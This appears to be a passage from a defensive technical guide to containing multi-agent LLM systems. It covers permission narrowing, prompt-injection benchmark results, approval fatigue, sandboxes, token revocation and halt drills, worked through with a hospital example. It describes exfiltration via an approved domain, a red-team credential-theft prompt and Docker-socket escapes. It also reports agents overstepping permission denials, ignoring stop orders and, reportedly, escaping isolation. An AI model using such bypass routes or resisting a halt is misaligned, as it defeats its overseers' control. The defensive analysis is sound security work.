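Suppose a physician asks the scheduling agent to move an appointment. The scheduling agent asks the reminder agent to tell the patient, and the reminder agent asks the clinical-data agent whether the patient must fast before a blood test. The table leaves out R and D, which narrow in the same way as A.

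| Who receives the task | Actions the role permits | Actions permitted in this task (A) | Forbidden combinations (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, at the start | All five listed here | Move appointments, read tests, read notes, email patient, email others | None |
| Scheduling agent | Move appointments, read tests, email patient, email others | Move appointments, read tests, email patient, email others | None |
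| Reminder agent | Read tests, email patient, email others | Read tests, email patient, email others | Read tests + email others |
| Clinical-data agent | Read tests, read notes | Read tests | Read tests + email others |

The calculation for the clinical-data agent is

{read tests, email patient, email others} ∩ {read tests, read notes} = {read tests}

The agent that receives the delegated task can normally read medical notes, but it can't for this task, because the scheduling agent had no such permission to pass on. This closes the route to the notes through the scheduling agent that was found in the inventory. One drawback is that the scheduling agent must have permission to read tests, which it never does itself, so that it can delegate that permission.

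The forbidden combination comes from the reminder agent's role. APC keeps a history of the session, so once the clinical-data agent has read a test, the reminder agent can email only the patient. An attacker might try to avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as saving confidential text to a file and then sending the file, but APC can also forbid longer sequences.

Every action must pass six checks, which include scope and combinations. As part of these checks, APC also verifies the agent's identity, ties the request to the current task, requires approval for high-impact actions, refuses to act if it can't write to the log, and compares the action with a purpose declared before the session. In Muruaga's measurements, the six checks together took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, excluding network delays.

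Muruaga's tests of APC assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the harmful call from the AgentDojo benchmark, so that a model's own resistance to prompt injection could not inflate the result. The tests covered 609 combinations of an AgentDojo user task and an attack.

| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
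|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite APC. In 14 of them, the harmful action was the same type as the legitimate task. For example, if a user asks an agent to create a calendar event, APC can't distinguish that event from one the attacker wants. The other four were able to delete files because the list of forbidden combinations didn't include "read, then delete".

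This weakness was larger on InjecAgent, where APC blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that cause direct harm still succeeded. They succeeded mostly because they need just one permitted action with harmful details, such as the wrong recipient. The hospital's records system would still have to check which patient each request concerns.

Muruaga also ran Progent, an earlier system with hand-written policies. It too stopped every attack in the available tests and left about as much legitimate work intact, which makes the 0% less distinctive. Careful rules for a known set of tasks may matter more than the choice of design.

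Few tests include several agents. APC gave the expected answer in all 99 of Muruaga's own delegation scenarios, which had between two and eight steps. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a four-agent system in which an attacker had compromised the agent that reviews requests. That agent bypassed genuine review, but a permission check outside the model still prevented unauthorised actions. The test of removing that check used only one random seed.

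### When the assumptions fail

Conflux's proof depends on complete provenance, which is hard to achieve in an ordinary office. If a receptionist pastes a patient's email into an appointment note, the system may record only the receptionist as the author. The agent may then do something the patient could not have requested directly.

Provenance can also mislead when it names every author correctly. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a gateway and forwards one genuine message while blocking another. At the hospital, a physician might write "move the appointment to Friday" and then "ignore that, the patient is away." If the attacker forwards only the first message, the record shows a physician with every necessary permission, and Conflux allows the move.

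Hossain and colleagues found that their own monitor, given complete records, detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 64% when the records were partial.

Wrong labels cause similar failures in SEAgent. Ji and colleagues had a language model label 80 tools and compared the labels with people's. Agreement was high overall but weakest on sensitivity, where the model rated a web-browsing tool "low" and people rated it "moderate". SEAgent's policies let untrusted content trigger low-sensitivity tools, so that error alone could let an attack through. Ji and colleagues recommend that people review the model's labels.

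Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested automatic labelling on 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult. When a simulated user banned a category of action, such as deleting, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. It also gave some ambiguous tools different labels on different runs. Both the software and the human labellers used only the tools' descriptions, so either could mislabel a tool whose description omitted some of what it did.

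APC depends on a correct list of action types and forbidden combinations. On one benchmark, two data-exporting tools were mislabeled as "write" instead of "send", and attacks using them succeeded. Removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%. APC also does not keep its history after a session ends, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next.

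All three designs assume that the attacker can't take over the enforcement point. That is reasonable for a small, well-protected gateway, but the gateway must also be the only route to the service. If the clinical-data agent has a key that works directly with the records system, it can bypass a refusal at the gateway. Agents may find such a route without an attacker's help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission.

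SEAgent's most doubtful premise is that agents escalate privileges only when outside attackers prompt them. In those interviews, several practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. The gym-booking assistant described earlier also went too far without any reported attack.

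This kind of overreach is an escalation by SEAgent's definition, but SEAgent's published policies flag paths that start with untrusted content or expose private data. If an agent cancels an appointment on its own initiative, there may be no such path, in which case SEAgent allows it. Conflux would also allow it if the physician may cancel appointments. APC could block it because cancelling was not part of the declared task, but only if someone had declared the task precisely enough.

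### Blocked legitimate work

An enforcement point that refused every action would prevent every escalation, so a security result means little without a measure of how much legitimate work is blocked. Muruaga measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed AgentDojo's legitimate tasks under two settings. The strict setting refused every action that needed approval, and the other simulated a person approving those actions.

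| Setting of the tasks | Completed without APC | Strict | With simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all 949 runs, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 with simulated approval. Such drops could be acceptable for an agent that makes payments but annoying for one that arranges meetings. They could be larger elsewhere, because Muruaga wrote rules for each group of tasks and corrected unworkable ones before the final runs.

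SEAgent blocked far less, raising only two false alarms on 214 ordinary tasks. Both occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove these false alarms, but it would also open a route for attackers, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

With Conflux, the number of safe tasks blocked depends on how precisely the company records authorship. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three methods on 208 simulated tasks that a system could complete safely. Counting everyone who might have written to a source blocked 35 of them, while counting only the actual, authenticated contributors blocked none. Checking only the person who made the request also blocked none, but it let through all 48 unsafe cases in a separate group. The simulation contained no language model,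 so it doesn't show how often a real agent would give up after a refusal.

Missing records also cause more legitimate work to be blocked if a system refuses whatever it can't verify. With complete records, Hossain and colleagues' monitor reduced the number of legitimate runs completed only slightly, from 104 to 100 of 120 (83.3%) for one model and from 110 to 106 of 120 (88.3%) for the other. With partial records, completion fell to 76.7%.

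### The limits of human approval

SEAgent and APC can both refer a decision to a person, which seems a natural way to avoid blocking useful work, but people approve too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone isn't proof of carelessness.

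Other evidence suggests that attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% became more lenient, and their scrutiny declined as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, users had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever that script contains.

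More information helps people decide which requests to approve, up to a point. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
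| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last interface showed reviewers, for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It may be better than the full log, but with only 20 people per interface, the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month would probably be less alert.

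Yan tested setting rules in advance, a possible way to avoid this fatigue, with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who set rules beforehand for four categories, such as spending money, blocked about 40%.

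The rules did worse because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. In a third group, a model reviewed each action first and correctly referred all seven overreaching ones to the user, but users approved 46% of them. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

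Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by letting a model, rather than the user, review actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users' other alternatives to manual approval were a sandbox that needs a lot of configuration and an unsafe option that turns off every prompt. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That is plausible given how people perform in these studies, but a model's judgement still can't give the guarantee that Conflux is meant to provide.

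For the hospital, a fixed rule is better wherever staff can decide the answer in advance, such as "the scheduling agent never reads psychiatric notes." An approval should cover one exact action. APC does this with a single-use token that stops working if the agent changes the recipient or any other detail. SEAgent's prompt, by contrast, includes an option to allow the same pattern permanently, which a tired user may choose to stop the questions. Hossain and colleagues suggest reserving human review for cases where the monitor lacks evidence, and telling reviewers what is missing. For example, a receptionist may know who wrote a pasted note even when the system can't identify the author.

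## Sandboxes and stopping an agent

A gateway can refuse the scheduling agent's request for a patient's record, but some actions never reach a gateway. For example, the agent might write and run a short script to find free slots in a clinic's spreadsheet. That script could also read other files on the server, start more programs or open its own connection to the internet. A sandbox limits what the script can do on the machine where it runs. If the agent does harm anyway, the hospital has to stop it and separately revoke its access.

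### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox's file rules specify which folders the agent can read and which it can change. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*. Process rules keep the agent's programs from interfering with others on the machine, and can cap their memory and running time. Any program the agent starts has to inherit the sandbox's restrictions, or a script could escape them by launching a second script. Network rules, also called egress controls, limit where the agent can send data. Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, in a broker like the one described earlier.

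File and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, warns that an agent with free network access could send out private keys it finds on the disk. An agent that can change system files could use those changes to gain network access.

According to the May 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read nearly the whole computer but change files only in the current project folder. Commands need approval to reach a new domain. These defaults protect a developer's files from damage much better than they keep secrets from the agent. A company can block commands from reading particular folders, but it first has to know which ones contain secrets.

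### Four ways to isolate code

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and network connections, and programs use it by making system calls. If sandboxed code can call the host's kernel directly, an attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel may be able to take over the whole machine. The main isolation methods differ in how much of the host's kernel they expose.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Cost in speed | Example |
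|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel and often many files | Very small | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux |
| Container | The kernel, but not the host's files or list of processes | Starting the container | Docker |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, but only through a second kernel that handles most calls | Starting the container, plus slower system calls | gVisor |
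| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Starting a separate kernel, plus memory for each machine | Firecracker |

On Linux, bubblewrap and containers use many of the same kernel features, so the first two methods can be more alike than they appear in the table. The main practical difference is that a container normally starts with its own files instead of a view of the host's files.

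gVisor, which Google developed, runs as an ordinary program between the agent's code and the host. It answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host. A virtual machine has a full kernel of its own, and a program called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to keep it apart from the host. Amazon built Firecracker to run many customers' code on the same servers. It leaves out most of the virtual hardware of an ordinary virtual machine, so it starts faster and has fewer parts to attack.

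Anthropic describes how sandboxing slows its own products but gives no timings. It calls the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. For claude.ai, which runs code in gVisor containers, it attributes the delay to starting the container, and for Cowork, which uses a virtual machine, to a full boot. The slowdown also depends on the task, as gVisor hardly slows a long calculation but can slow a script that opens thousands of small files. Few of these delays matter when an agent's model takes several seconds to generate each step, unless the agent starts a new sandbox for every command.

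After Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, it measured an 84% drop in permission prompts, because commands could run freely inside the sandbox. Fewer prompts make the tool more convenient and may reduce approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Stronger isolation also caused practical problems. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so the agent could still respond and help with the error. Customers' security teams then found that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

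In Anthropic's experience, the established components (gVisor, the hypervisor and the system-call filters) held, while software it wrote around them failed. Three vulnerabilities in Claude Code came from code that ran too early. A downloaded project could include a settings file containing a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking the user whether to trust the folder. A sandbox can't contain code that runs before its rules apply. This is one company's record, but it suggests the hospital should spend less time comparing kernels and more time checking its own configuration.

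### Requests from inside a sandbox

Even perfect isolation of code would not have prevented the attack in McKinsey's hospital example. The scheduling agent needs to contact other agents to do its job, so the hospital would leave a network route open even if the agent ran in a virtual machine that nobody could break out of. Once compromised, the agent could use that route to request a patient's record, and the clinical-data agent could send the record from its own sandbox. Neither agent would have touched a forbidden file or contacted a forbidden address, so only a permission check on the request could have stopped the attack.

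The same thing can happen on a single computer. Docker, the container software, has a privileged background service that accepts commands through a special file called a socket. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed code access to this socket effectively gives it access to the host computer. From inside the sandbox, the code can send Docker commands to do what the code can't do itself, which makes Docker a confused deputy.

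Tools can also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with databases and other programs on the host. It treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. This is reasonable for a desktop product, but the virtual machine does not limit what those tools do when the agent calls them. Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools and external tools follow separate permission rules.

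Answers from other agents also carry a risk. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's answer more than it would trust the original web page, an attacker who manipulates the sub-agent can exploit that extra trust.

A proxy that examines each request can narrow the opening. Dworken and Weller-Davies, writing for Anthropic, describe one for Git, the system developers use to store and share versions of code. The proxy checks the authentication token, branch name and destination repository before passing on a command, so an agent can save its work only to permitted branches and repositories. The hospital's gateway should likewise check which patient and which calendar an appointment request concerns.

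### Shared storage, broad egress and credentials left inside

If two sandboxes can write to the same folder, their agents can exchange data through it that a log of messages misses. The scheduling agent might save a list of patients in a shared temporary folder, and a reporting agent with internet access might read it. The file could also carry a prompt injection from one agent to the other. Giving each agent a private folder prevents both problems, and a gateway can transfer the few results that agents need to share.

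Storage that one agent keeps between tasks has a similar weakness. Anthropic notes that an injection saved in an agent's memory or working folder loads again each time the agent starts, so deleting the sandbox after each task helps only if the hospital doesn't copy everything into the next one. Some files are also dangerous because of how other programs use them. For example, if an agent can edit the commands that a computer runs when an employee logs in, its code will later run outside the sandbox with the employee's rights.

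An otherwise sound sandbox can fail if it allows too much outbound traffic. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic now uses a proxy that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

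Approving a destination therefore means approving everything an agent can do there. For the hospital's calendar service, this could include sending the invitations with attachments mentioned earlier. A filter that reads only the destination's name also can't inspect the contents of encrypted connections. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might disguise a connection to an unapproved host as one to an approved host. Companies that need a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic, but that proxy will then handle all the agent's data unencrypted.

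Keeping credentials inside the sandbox can make a small mistake serious. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code during an authorised test. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training against prompt injection didn't help, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations could have stopped the theft. If a broker outside the sandbox had held the credentials, the agent would have found none in the file.

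### A sandbox for the scheduling agent

The settings below assume that the harness runs outside the sandbox and calls the model from there, as in Cowork's later design. The sandbox runs only the scripts the agent writes. The size and time limits are examples, which the hospital should adjust after watching normal tasks.

| Resource | Setting |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A gVisor container, new for each task |
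| Files to read | The task's own folder and the program libraries it needs |
| Files to change | The task's own folder, up to 200 MB |
| Processes | No administrator rights, at most 20 processes, 1 GB of memory and 10 minutes |
| Network | The hospital's agent gateway only, with no outside name lookups |
| Credentials | None inside; the broker adds them to approved requests |
| Shared storage | None; results leave as a form with named fields |
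| Failure to start | The task goes to a receptionist |

gVisor suits this agent because its scripts handle spreadsheets and notes from outsiders, while other agents run in the same cloud account. Firecracker would give a stronger boundary, but it needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, which some rented servers don't offer. The rule on name lookups is there because a program can hide data in the name it asks to look up.

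The gateway would let the agent reach only the calendar and the reminder agent, in line with its inventory record. It would also block calendar invitations to outside addresses.

A hospital that used Claude Code to run the scripts could write the file and network rules like this:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
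      "denyRead": ["~/", "/srv"],
      "allowRead": ["/srv/scheduling/task"],
      "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["agent-gateway.hospital.example"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

Several of these lines replace defaults that a hospital would not want. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs commands without it; `failIfUnavailable` makes it stop instead. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can normally propose running it outside the sandbox if the user approves. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes that option. Claude Code also normally merges lists from administrators, users and projects, so an employee could add a folder or a domain to the hospital's list. The two settings with "Managed" in their names prevent this.

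This file doesn't govern the agent's other tools or set the limits on memory and running time, which would come from the container. To test the configuration, staff could run a script that tries to read a file in another agent's folder, contact an outside address and start a twenty-first process. All three attempts should fail, and each should leave a log entry.

### OpenAI's measures after July 2026

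OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI announced its first set of corrective measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each type of job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

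OpenAI made lasting changes by strengthening the sandboxes for code that models write and adding network controls designed to stop one compromised job or supporting service from opening a path to the internet by itself. It reduced standing privileges (access that stays on when nobody is using it) and removed potentially vulnerable services that jobs had shared. It also began building automated attacks, run by its own models, to test the boundaries continuously.

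Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible, but the job could still run for up to an hour after detection even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

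The 26 August account sets out clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a job and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. It is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage between training and release, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary around the whole cluster of computers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from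 research to use by employees, and another before release.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, model output stops too. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from cached permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

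The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. On 20 September, before OpenAI published these measures, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. In a case like that, deciding sooner would save much more time than a faster switch.

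OpenAI can cut a model in training off from the internet because the model doesn't need it. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. A hospital's agents have similarly broad access from their first day, so the hospital also has to rely less on isolation. It can still follow the principle that no single failure should let an agent out of its sandbox, and it can place its stop control outside the agent's own software.

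### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Halting the model's output prevents an agent from choosing another step, but a script the agent has already started may keep running until something shuts down the sandbox. A request that another agent has accepted will also continue unless the hospital stops that agent's work.

Sandboxing or stopping an agent does not cancel its credentials. Suppose the scheduling agent receives a 60-minute token at 10:00, an attacker copies it at 10:03, and staff stop the agent at 10:05. The copied token may still work for another 55 minutes, until 11:00, unless the hospital revokes it and the records system checks for revocation.

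Many systems don't check whether a token has been revoked. They verify its signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast and works even if the server is down, but they can't tell a revoked token from a valid one. A system can instead query the server about each token (token introspection) or receive notices of revoked tokens. To save time, it may store each result for a minute or so, and a revoked token can keep working until the stored result expires. The 35-second delay in Control Room has a similar cause.

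Let L be the token's lifetime and t the time between its issue and the stop. If staff revoke the token r minutes after the stop, and the records system stores answers for c minutes, then

time a copy can still work = the smaller of (L − t) and (r + c)

Without a revocation check, it is L − t. The table assumes that staff stop the agent after five minutes and that the attacker opens one record every two seconds.

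| Token lifetime | Revocation check | Time left for the copy | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | 55 minutes | 1,650 |
| 10 minutes | None | 5 minutes | 150 |
| 60 minutes | Revoked after 2 minutes, answers stored for 1 | 3 minutes | 90 |

Shortening the token's lifetime gives most of the benefit without changing the records system, and it works even when nobody notices the theft. Tying the token to the agent's private key adds further protection because a stolen copy can't be used without the key.

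An attacker can exchange tokens to keep access after an agent is stopped. In the earlier hospital example, a 30-minute task token could be exchanged for a five-minute token, which the clinical-data agent could exchange for a one-minute token to the records system. An attacker with the task token and the agent's private key could make each exchange just before the current token expired. If staff stopped the agent after five minutes, access could last another 31 minutes (25 + 5 + 1). Responders should therefore tell the authorization server to refuse all further exchanges for that task. After that, only tokens already issued for the records system would work there, and those expire within a minute. OpenAI warns that a broker can stop issuing new credentials, but responders still have to deal with the ones already in use.

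If the hospital revokes access without stopping the agent, the agent can still use the data it has already read, send it through any route that needs no credential, or look for another way to finish the task. The hospital should start both actions together, ideally with one command, so that nobody has to remember the second during an emergency.

Keeping the agent's credential separate from the employee's also makes it easier to cut off the agent alone. In Cowork, each session gets a limited token that the company can revoke without affecting the user's own access. If the scheduling agent used a physician's login instead, revoking it would lock the physician out of patient records during a clinic.

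### A contingency plan

OpenAI recommends that a response plan cover four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For the hospital's scheduling agent, the plan could look like this:

1. **Stop.** Halt the model's output and shut down the agent's running scripts. Save a copy of the sandbox's disk first if that takes only seconds, because a sandbox that deletes itself also deletes evidence.
2. **Revoke.** Block new tokens for the affected task, revoke existing ones and confirm that the calendar, the reminder agent and the records system refuse them.
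3. **Trace delegated work.** Use the task identifiers in the logs to find every request the agent passed on. Cancel those still waiting, and list those already finished.
4. **Repair.** Restore wrong appointments, contact affected patients and replace any credential the agent could have read. Check saved notes and memory for injected text.
5. **Restart.** Fix the cause, repeat the attack against the repaired system and restore access in stages.

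Responders should revoke only as much authority as needed to contain the problem. If one task has gone wrong, they can end that task and leave the others running. If the agent's software or a shared tool is compromised, they need to use the inventory to find and stop every agent copy that uses it.

Tracing the tasks an agent has delegated can take longer than stopping the agent. The reminder agent may have queued 40 text messages for the next morning, and those would go out even though the scheduling agent stopped the day before. Each delegated task should have an expiry time, so that it is eventually cancelled automatically if nobody finds it.

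Repair is harder when the agent is stopped partway through a task. To move an appointment, the agent may cancel the old slot before booking the new one, and if it is stopped between the two steps, the patient has no appointment. The hospital can avoid this by having the calendar make both changes as one operation, or by having the agent book the new slot first. Some harm can't be repaired, such as the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to an outsider.

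#### Who may order a halt

Stopping the scheduling agent when nothing is wrong causes some delay, but stopping it too late may expose hundreds of records. The hospital should therefore make the agent easy to stop and hard to restart. Any receptionist on duty could pause it, and the security team could also revoke its credentials and stop connected agents. Restarting it would require agreement from both the agent's owner and someone from security, so that the person under pressure to clear a backlog can't decide alone.

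Software can act faster than any of them, but OpenAI advises limiting automated responses to bounded actions that the company has approved in advance. Pausing one task after the agent tries to contact an unapproved address would qualify, but shutting down every agent in the hospital would not, because an attacker could then cause an outage by triggering a false alarm. If an outside provider runs the agent, the contract should specify how the hospital can order a halt at night and how quickly the provider must comply.

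The hospital also has to decide what happens when the stop control fails. Control Room halts models in that case, which is the safer choice for research. For a scheduling agent, halting is acceptable only if appointments can continue some other way.

#### Keeping appointments going

When a scheduling agent is stopped, receptionists can take over if they have direct access to the calendar. If the agent normally handles 60 changes an hour and the receptionists can manage 24, the backlog grows by 36 an hour, and a four-hour halt leaves 144 requests waiting. Staff need a rule for which requests to handle first, which might prioritize cancer referrals and any appointment within the next two days. The calendar must stay available when the agent's gateway is off, and staff need their own logins to it.

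Switching to a second agent is risky because, if it uses the same model, tools and instructions, the attack that worked on the first agent will probably work on it too. A simple program that only cancels and confirms appointments would be a better substitute, because text in a patient's note can't make it do anything else.

#### Drills

OpenAI recommends running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one for a compromised tool or connection and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The hospital could run both with fake patients. During the drill, staff copy one of the agent's test tokens, leave a delegated message in the reminder agent's queue and then raise the alarm. They try the copied token every 30 seconds until the records system rejects it.

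A first drill might produce these made-up results:

| Event | Time after the alert |
|---|---|
| Duty manager orders a halt | 11 minutes |
| Model output stops | 12 minutes |
| Last script ends | 19 minutes |
| Records system first refuses the copied token | 41 minutes |
| Staff find and cancel the delegated message | 2 hours 10 minutes |

A faster stop button would save this hospital at most a minute. Adding a revocation check at the records system could save almost half an hour, and searching the reminder agent's queue by task identifier could save more. The hospital should repeat the drill after major changes to the agent and run at least one drill on a weekend, when the head of outpatient scheduling is away and someone else has to decide.
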